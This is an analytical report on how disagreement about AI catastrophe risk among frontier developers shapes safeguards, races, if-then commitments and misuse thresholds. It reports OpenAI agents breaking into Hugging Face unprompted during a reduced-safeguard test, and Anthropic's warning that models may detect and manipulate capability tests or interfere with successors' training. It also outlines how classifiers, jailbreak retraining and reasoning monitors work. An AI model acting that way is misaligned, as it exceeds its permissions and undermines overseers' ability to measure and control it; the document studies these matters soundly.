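Two of the signatories had resigned by early October. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it and raced anyway.

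If Coxon is right, persuading everyone at OpenAI to share Anthropic's view of the danger would not be enough to stop OpenAI from competing, since Anthropic holds that view and still competes. His account is one person's impression, and people who resign in protest are not typical employees. But his account is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

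The September newsletter also gave the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged the risk from current models to be low. He has stayed at Anthropic. Employees who think the danger is grave might leave to avoid contributing to it or stay in the hope of reducing it, so whether they resign depends on what they think they can achieve inside the company as well as on how likely they think a disaster is.

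David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which describe how the company tested a model and what it found. By early October he had quit and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of the company's safety work, though a departing employee may also have grievances that outsiders cannot check. By signing in July, he had agreed with OpenAI's official position on pacing, but that evidently did not reassure him about how the company handled danger from day to day.

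### Sorting by belief

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took his advice, or worried people merely tended to avoid certain employers, the companies' cultures could change without anyone changing their mind.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are seriously worried about catastrophe. Each year, 20 per cent of the worried staff and 5 per cent of the others leave. The company fills every vacancy, but its reputation puts worried applicants off, so only one new employee in ten is worried. After three years, the worried share of the staff has fallen from 30 per cent to about 17 per cent. Fewer people are then left to object when a manager wants to shorten a test, and objecting becomes lonelier for those who remain, which may make them leave faster.

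If the people who leave join a more cautious competitor, that company becomes even more cautious, and the difference between the two companies grows. Something like this has already happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. He signed the 2026 petition as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic's higher signing rate may therefore be due as much to who chooses to work there as to what people learn after they arrive.

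People also change jobs for money, computing power or interesting colleagues, and they take their beliefs with them, which mixes the companies' staff together again. Zhao came to Meta from OpenAI in 2025, when Meta was making very large offers to its competitors' researchers. Without that recruitment, Meta might well have had fewer senior signatories. Amodei reports that competitors copy the safety practices that attract recruits to Anthropic, which suggests that a company losing cautious applicants may also change its behaviour to win them back.

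Bengio wants people to leave the frontier companies altogether, which would have a different effect from moving between them. When a worried researcher goes from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI becomes less cautious and Anthropic more so. If the researcher leaves for a university instead, no competitor becomes more cautious. Anthropic probably employs the largest share of worried researchers, so it could lose the most. If it did, the companies' cultures would grow more alike, but only because the most cautious company had become less so. However, the researchers who left could speak more freely and might advise governments or outside evaluators, and enough resignations at once could slow a company down.

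## How far does a difference in risk estimates change the safeguards a company thinks adequate?

Disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe hinders a common standard only if it makes companies want different safeguards. A simple model with invented numbers roughly illustrates how much the disagreement changes the safeguards they want. The model leaves out competition at first.

Suppose a company can buy units of safeguards, such as testing, security or monitoring, at a cost of C each. It believes that a catastrophe has probability p if it buys none, and that it would lose L if one happened. Each unit cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, so s units reduce the risk to p·e^(−ks), where k measures how well the safeguards work. The company wants to minimise the cost of the safeguards plus the average loss from a catastrophe:

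total cost = C·s + p·e^(−ks)·L

The first units remove a lot of risk for the money and later ones remove less. The company should stop when one more unit would cost as much as the loss it prevents on average, which happens when C = kpL·e^(−ks). Solving for s gives the best choice:

s* = (1/k)·ln(kpL/C)

This holds when kpL is greater than C. Otherwise even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the company buys nothing.

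Suppose each unit costs $500 million and halves the risk (so k is about 0.69). A cautious company puts the risk at 10 per cent and a sceptical one at 0.1 per cent. Both count a loss of $1 trillion. A third, selfish company agrees with the cautious one about the risk but counts only the $10 billion it would lose itself.

| Company | Risk without safeguards | Loss it counts | Units it buys | Cost | Remaining risk, by its own estimate |
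|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | $1 trillion | 7.1 | $3.6 billion | 0.07% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 0.5 | $0.2 billion | 0.07% |
| Selfish | 10% | $10 billion | 0.5 | $0.2 billion | 7.2% |

The cautious and sceptical companies accept the same remaining risk, because substituting s* into the formula gives a risk of C/(kL), which does not depend on p. Both companies could therefore sign a standard that limited the risk to 0.07 per cent and sincerely say that they met it. But the cautious company would put the sceptical one's risk at about 7 per cent, a hundred times the limit.

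*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that agreed limits on risk would be useful, partly because they would stop companies from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. It concedes that the risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a limit rewards companies for producing low estimates. It therefore recommends using such limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. That is sensible because testing a model's abilities leaves less room for differing estimates of risk.

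The gap between two companies' spending on safeguards is (1/k)·ln(p₁/p₂), so it depends on the ratio of their risk estimates. Estimates of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent are about 6.6 halvings apart, which in this model means a $3.3 billion difference in spending. Estimates of 10 and 20 per cent are only one halving apart. If the model is roughly right, the difference between Musk's published estimate and Amodei's should hardly matter, while anyone who really puts the risk at zero will buy no safeguards. Real safeguards are less divisible than the model assumes, however, so a small difference in estimates could decide whether a company delays a release by six months or not at all.

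Companies may also disagree about how well safeguards work. If the cautious company thought each unit cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, it would buy about 29 units. If it thought each unit cut the risk by only 0.4 per cent, it would buy none. So a company with few safeguards may think either that the danger is small or that no safeguard it could buy would reduce the danger much.

The selfish company behaves like the sceptical one, although it thinks the risk is a hundred times higher. Its position is realistic because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, a company that could not pay for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. An outsider who sees only their behaviour cannot tell the two companies apart, yet they need different remedies. Better evidence might change the sceptical company's mind, but the selfish company already believes the evidence and would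 need liability or a law to change its behaviour.

### The unilateralist's curse

A catastrophe caused by one developer would hurt everybody, so the public's risk depends heavily on whichever developer is least worried. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why such disagreement is dangerous even when nobody is selfish.

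Bostrom and his co-authors considered a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member acts if they honestly judge that it would do more good than harm. Some members will judge the action too favourably and others too harshly. The harsh judgements make no difference, because the most favourable one determines whether anyone acts. The group therefore acts too often, even if its members are right on average. They called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

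If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, and they judge independently, then:

chance that at least one releases = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If three developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong release would be about 14 per cent. With nine developers, it would be 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 per cent.

Real developers do not judge independently, because they hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and run similar tests. If all nine relied on a single test with a 5 per cent chance of missing the danger, the chance of any wrong release would be only 5 per cent, but if the test did miss the danger, all nine would make the same mistake.

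The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when a plan needs everyone to take part. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can block a resolution. Suppose a slowdown would be wise but needs all nine developers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses is again about 37 per cent. Disagreement therefore reduces the chance of a joint slowdown, in addition to making a careless release more likely.

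They suggest three remedies. Developers could share their data and reasoning before acting. Each could correct for the curse privately by asking what it would believe if it knew that everyone else had decided against release. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the problem. The third remedy is to let the group decide. If nine developers, each with the same independent 5 per cent chance of error, took a majority vote, the chance of wrongly approving the release would fall from 37 per cent to about 1 in 30,000.

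Scientists have occasionally deferred to a group like this. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they settled on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February. But a vote among AI developers would have a built-in bias. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, some people cannot take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. For example, a researcher who left a frontier company because they thought the work was too dangerous would have no vote.

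Bostrom and his co-authors also admit that the historical evidence for their advice is mixed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had deferred to his colleagues, he would not have leaked them. The argument for deference is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible.

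### Races between developers who disagree

The curse arises even among developers who care only about the common good. Competition gives them a further reason to release too early. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

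When no team knows how capable it or its competitors are, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much their capabilities can vary, and e is their "enmity", which is 1 if teams consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster and 0 if they do not mind who wins. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five have an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero.

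All of these teams agree about the risk. If one of them thought cutting its precautions was only a tenth as dangerous as the others believed, it would cut them further. The others would then be less likely to win, so they would have less to lose from taking risks and would probably cut their own precautions. A sceptical developer can therefore lead developers who don't share its view to lower their safeguards.

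Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled differing beliefs directly. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Deploying costs I, and a catastrophe would cost each side D. If each side believes that it has a probability π of deploying safely, then the advantage of going first is:

π_self·V − I + D·(π_self − π_rival)

When the two probabilities are equal, the last term is zero and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on who deploys or when, because each side expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second. But if a side thinks it is safer than its rival, the last term is positive. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", because going first now seems to save the world from the rival's mistakes.

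Suppose deploying costs $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A developer that thinks it and its rival each have a 95 per cent chance of deploying safely will go first if the prize is worth more than about $53 billion. If it thinks the rival's chance is only 92 per cent, the threshold falls to about $21 billion. If it also believes a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, it will go first even if the prize is worth nothing. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make a developer move faster if it trusts itself more than its competitors. Tan reads statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as versions of this argument, though they cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

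Tan's results depend on the assumption that somebody will deploy soon whatever anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dropped that assumption and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. If the leader pauses, the danger falls until its competitor catches up. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low, and either racing or pacing can happen when it is moderate. When the risk is high, pacing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. The firms pace themselves purely to protect their own profits, without government intervention or concern for the public.

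This model also assumes that both firms agree on the danger. If one firm thought the risk was low enough to justify racing and the other thought it was high, the worried firm could not count on its competitor to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries rather than firms, and in one situation the two sides make different choices. Each side prefers to pause if the risk is above a threshold, which depends partly on how far ahead that side is. A front-runner that expects to win anyway may pause while the other side keeps racing. When the two are nearly level, fear of being overtaken is more likely to make both race.

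The models also lead to different conclusions about whether developers should know more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues found that the chance of disaster with two teams rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both know everyone's capabilities, because a team with a close competitor takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its competitor can respond. Their conclusion probably fits AI companies better, because companies release models repeatedly and can react to one another, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions only once.

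Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow a race, and might speed it up by making each side more afraid of the other's mistakes. The July 2026 breach is some evidence against this, since OpenAI paused its training and several leaders then called for slower progress. But most of them wanted competitors to slow down too, as one would expect from his account.

### Promises that take effect only if a warning sign appears

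Companies that disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky called this an "appealing compromise" between people who expect the capability soon and people who expect it late or never. The first group expects the commitment to bring real safeguards, while the second expects it to require little more than some tests.

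The cautious and sceptical companies from the first model can show how this might work. Suppose the warning sign is a model that copies itself out of a closed test without anyone asking it to, and that a catastrophe can happen only after this sign. Then:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the sign appears × chance of catastrophe if it does

The cautious company thinks the sign has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, and the sceptical company thinks 0.5 per cent. Both think that if it appeared, the chance of catastrophe without safeguards would be 20 per cent. Multiplying these probabilities gives their original estimates of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so they disagree only about how likely the sign is. If it did appear, both would want 8.1 units of safeguards, costing $4.1 billion.

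A promise to do so would cost the cautious company about $2 billion on average and the sceptical one about $20 million. If a standard required the cautious company's 7.1 units immediately, the sceptical company would have to pay $3.6 billion and would presumably refuse. Both companies would also have to pay for tests, but otherwise, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes, such promises need not slow development until the condition is met.

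The bargain fails if the companies disagree about what the sign would mean. Suppose the sceptical company thinks the sign has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, but that a catastrophe would follow only 0.2 per cent of the time. Its overall estimate is still 0.1 per cent, but the promise would now cost it an average of $2 billion for safeguards it considers mostly unnecessary. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who does not believe in AGI, seems to be the kind of sceptic who could make the promise at little expected cost. Jensen Huang of Nvidia may not be, because he trusts engineers to fix whatever goes wrong.

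The cautious company also takes a risk by agreeing to wait for a warning sign, because the sign may not come early enough to put the safeguards in place before a catastrophe.

### How these promises fail

Companies may disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. The Carnegie Endowment's account anticipated much of this difficulty. A model might fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly, or pass because it had memorised similar problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold. A promise that takes effect when a company cannot rule out the danger would have applied to those models, but one that requires proof of the danger might not have.

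Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy while working there, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross. He expected companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", as Anthropic had with biological weapons, unable to show either that the risk was low or that it was high. During that time, a sceptic can reasonably say that nothing has happened yet.

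*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* tries to avoid the problem by asking what warning signs people would have written down in 2020. It argues that AI has since shown all or nearly all of them, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what to do. But it concedes that people could dispute whether AI has shown them. People also tend to find a capability less alarming after using it for a year without disaster, and it is hard to say whether they have learned something about the risk or merely got used to it.

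A company that publicly calls the danger remote may privately expect the warning sign soon. If it promised to act when the sign appeared, it would expect to have to do so soon, so it has reason to refuse or to ask for vague wording. Offering companies the promise is therefore a useful test of whether their scepticism is sincere. Refusal should raise doubts but isn't proof of insincerity, since a company may disagree about what the sign means or expect its competitors to cheat.

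DuPont also made a conditional promise, to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they were dangerous. The wording left the company to decide when the evidence met that standard, and it took fourteen years to decide that it had.

A company may also withdraw the promise once it becomes expensive. The sceptical company in the example counts the whole $1 trillion loss, so it would still want to pay the $4.1 billion if the sign appeared. The selfish company would prefer to spend about $0.7 billion, and could save the rest by changing its policy. After Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

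Karnofsky replied that he had hoped people who did not share his estimates would support conditional rules, and that governments would then turn those rules into law. He said that voluntary pauses had never been his main hope, and that he had always favoured escape clauses for a company whose competitors did not make similar promises. His 2024 account supports him on both points, since in it he discussed such clauses and wrote that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to keep risks low. But the critic recalled many Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding, and an escape clause makes any promise depend on what the least cautious competitor does.

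To make withdrawal more costly, Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy a model, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of $3 billion would be enough to remove the selfish company's reason to break its promise. A sincere sceptic expects never to forfeit the deposit, so it would lose little beyond the use of the money. Tan warns that a developer might still give up its deposit if it thought winning the race would bring total dominance.

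Governments could enforce such promises instead. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for countries, including at least the United States and China, to agree in advance on what to do if AI comes too close to a loss of control. They would still need to agree on what counts as too close and who decides.

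## Do companies that disagree about misalignment agree on safeguards against misuse?

Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of if-then promises, so comparing them helps show which dangers each company takes seriously enough to make promises about. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. Eleven covered chemical or biological weapons, eleven covered cyberattacks, and six covered AI systems that do AI research. Only three listed loss of control or misalignment as a danger in its own right.

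Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new documents. The table includes these, and uses METR's findings for the other companies.

| Company | Date of evidence | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | AI research done by AI | Loss of control or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the 2026 document |
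| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as "advanced autonomy" |
| Amazon | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral, DeepSeek | December 2025 | No framework on METR's list | – | – | – |

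The differences partly follow the leaders' beliefs. Meta's leaders have been unusually sceptical of catastrophic risk, and its framework covered only misuse, while Elon Musk's xAI covered loss of control. OpenAI fits this pattern less well. Its main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has a separate category for loss of control. OpenAI probably added that category more because of the law than because of a change of belief.

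The headings can also mislead. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR found cyber operations in an earlier version. Yet Anthropic held back its Mythos model that April because of cyber risk. Anthropic's policy also covered misalignment before the topic had its own heading. If a model passed a certain threshold for AI research, Anthropic had to explain what misaligned goals the model might pursue and what the company had done about them.

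### How misuse safeguards work

A company first has to find out what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual ways to test a model's hacking ability. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model tries to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range simulates a whole company's network. Testers can also run a controlled trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only a search engine. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards help.

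These tests have weaknesses besides memorised answers. A cyber range usually has no defenders trying to stop the attack. Developers also give their models different tools during tests, so companies' results are hard to compare.

If the tests show a dangerous ability, a developer can try to weaken it by removing the relevant material from the next model's training data. This method is appealing because it leaves users no filter to trick, but it can also remove knowledge that honest users need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) treats the method's effectiveness as an open question.

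Filters are meant to stop people from using the ability without removing it from the model. In 2024, Anthropic described a system in which small AI models, called classifiers, would read each request, and each answer as the main model wrote it, so that the system could cut off a dangerous answer partway through. Another small model would scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards), staff would retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

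Filters inevitably block some honest users. Suppose people send a model a million questions about computer security, and 100 of them come from criminals. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the criminals' questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless questions would come from people trying to protect their own systems.

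Companies therefore give some vetted users freer access. Anthropic planned to judge applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress about two such programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. He said the aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

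### Fable, Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and explained in its announcement that they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

This arrangement lets a hospital's security team use abilities that Anthropic would not want to give to everyone. Anthropic can also improve Fable's filters soon after someone gets around them, without training a new model. But the model still has the dangerous abilities, so anyone who stole the weights could use them without the filters. Anthropic also has to judge its applicants correctly, and keep reassessing them, since a trustworthy organisation can hire someone who would misuse the model.

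The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to reduce its model's hacking ability itself. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

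Most of the improvement remained, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that understands a program well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it. Still, the model could be a good deal less dangerous than its score of 81 per cent suggests if the points lost through the removal came mainly from the hardest tasks, which matter most for attacks on well-defended targets.

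Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it cannot rely on filters that users can switch off, and changing the training data is one of the few ways it can limit misuse. It had no framework on METR's list, but it still accepted a lower score on a test that customers might care about. Concern about misuse evidently extends beyond the companies that publish frameworks.

### What the Forum's members have agreed

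The Frontier Model Forum now has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their agreement is most developed on biology. The forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all six used variations on the same threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon significantly more than other resources could. The company should then investigate further or add safeguards, but it is not required to withhold the model on that basis alone.

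The members had not agreed on what "significantly" means or what to compare the model with. OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. The choice matters because publicly available tools keep improving. Suppose each new model makes a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the best model already available. No single release looks significant, but after ten of them a novice is about six times as likely to succeed. Comparing each model with the tools of a fixed year avoids this problem, though the comparison becomes less informative as the rest of the world changes.

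The Forum has since published a list of possible safeguards, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warned of a newer threat, that an AI agent and a specialised biology program might be dangerous together even if each seemed safe when tested alone.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported an emerging consensus on two thresholds for cyberattacks. One is significant help to people with little hacking expertise, and the other is a model that can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The companies' own wording varied more than it did for biology. Amazon's threshold concerned someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while Google DeepMind's concerned any help that would add harm "at severe scale". Meta also counted large-scale fraud. The frameworks generally left out government-backed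 expert hackers, although the Forum conceded that these hackers might be able to do the most harm.

The Forum's nuclear work is much less advanced and has produced no common threshold. The Forum held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025 and published what it called preliminary findings. An attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, which guards and fences protect, so a model's knowledge matters less than it does in biology. Companies also cannot easily design a test without knowing how real plants are protected, and much of that information is classified. The members may well agree about the danger but be unable to write a threshold for it.

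The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that all six members also share information privately, under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. According to the report, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should handle requests that could be either harmless or harmful. The Forum planned to invite other frontier developers to take part in a trial.

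Outsiders cannot check how much each company contributes, so a member could share very little without the public finding out. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help criminals, but the agreement has nothing like the grades that INPO gives to nuclear plants.

### Why misuse is easier to agree about

Companies can study misuse without predicting what a future AI system will want, because the culprits are people whom they can already observe. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyber operations, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI. The Forum suggests that companies also study past disasters such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017.

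The common thresholds also avoid that question because they concern what a person could do with a model. A tester can partly measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Even a sceptic about AGI such as Mistral's Arthur Mensch could accept the result of such a trial, though he would have much less reason to accept an argument about whether a model was secretly pursuing its own goals.

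Governments want this protection too. They have long had agencies that deal with biological weapons, nuclear security and cyberattacks, whose staff can tell a company what worries them. Anthropic has worked with the US Department of Energy to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology, according to news coverage listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page. Meserole said many developers had their own voluntary channels to the US government.

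Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed on much less that is specific to misalignment than to misuse. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs up to July 2026. Five have biology in the title or subject, while only one, on monitoring models' written reasoning, is mainly relevant to misalignment. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) also addresses misalignment by covering AI systems that improve themselves.

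The companies may agree on misuse safeguards partly because these cost them little. A filter that annoys a few thousand customers loses a company much less money than delaying a model for months, so even a company that thinks catastrophe unlikely will adopt one. The companies have also reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest terms undefined. Their agreement on misuse is real, but it might be weaker if the safeguards cost as much as a slowdown.

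### Where the agreement runs out

OpenAI's Astra model shows how much the companies' thresholds still differ. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for such a model even during development.

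A much weaker model could have crossed Amazon's threshold, which requires only that the model help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable flaws. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, though the company might well have restricted such a model anyway. Three companies could therefore test the same model and agree on the results, but have different public commitments about which precautions to take.

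They also differ on how strong the safeguards should be, and on misuse, too, Anthropic commits to less than it recommends for the industry. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic promises only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the threat. It recommends security that could withstand well-resourced attackers but does not promise it. Competition therefore weakens promises about misuse as well as promises to pause.

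Some companies have not published a framework. METR counted twenty companies that had agreed since 2024 to publish one, but only twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the twelve. A company without a published framework may still have safeguards, as Moonshot does, but outsiders have no framework to hold it to.

One company's weak safeguards can also undo another's strong ones, because a criminal whom Fable refuses can try a different model. Meserole was particularly worried about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model without permission. The new model acquires many of the original's abilities but none of its filters. He noted that critics have accused DeepSeek of copying American models in this way, and that attackers have used DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks.

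### Do misuse safeguards also protect against misalignment?

Some do, because these safeguards limit what a model can do whether a person is directing it or it is acting on its own. A model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a criminal and less able to break out of a test. Strong security around the weights makes it harder for a spy to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the company's 2025 policy, concludes that a model with a high level of hacking ability probably requires safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

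Filters on customers' requests help much less against misalignment, because they are designed to catch people with bad intentions. No malicious user was directing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This test, which was meant to protect the public from misuse, gave misaligned agents the opportunity to break in.

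Vetting users has a similar limit. Anthropic can establish that a biomedical laboratory is honest before giving it Mythos, but this doesn't show how Mythos will behave when it works unsupervised. A company's own staff are also trusted users, and Anthropic expects misalignment to be most dangerous, at least in the near term, inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

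Capability tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can. A biology student in a controlled trial has no reason to do badly on purpose, but Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them. To rule out sabotage, the company wants evidence about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. That evidence is much harder to produce, and companies have less of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the companies' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and typically amounted to a list of research directions.

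OpenAI's response to Astra combined the two kinds of protection. It isolated its test environments, restricted the model's network access, and began monitoring Astra's written reasoning for misalignment and risky actions, including during training. The monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

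A company that thinks loss of control is science fiction could still accept the first two measures. An agent that breaks into another firm's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, whatever the reason for its behaviour, so isolating it is ordinary computer security. Such a company would have less reason to spend a fifth more on computing to look for bad intentions it believes the model doesn't have.

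## Is publishing a model's weights a safety measure or a hazard?

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. An open-weights release lets anyone download them. Under restricted release, the developer keeps them secret and limits who can use the model or what they can do with it. Companies disagree about which approach is safer, even when they agree on which abilities are dangerous.

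### The letters of July 2026

The dispute intensified after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies published an open letter opposing such restrictions (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so that weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Amazon, Meta, Mistral and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also signed. Anthropic was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum that did not sign.

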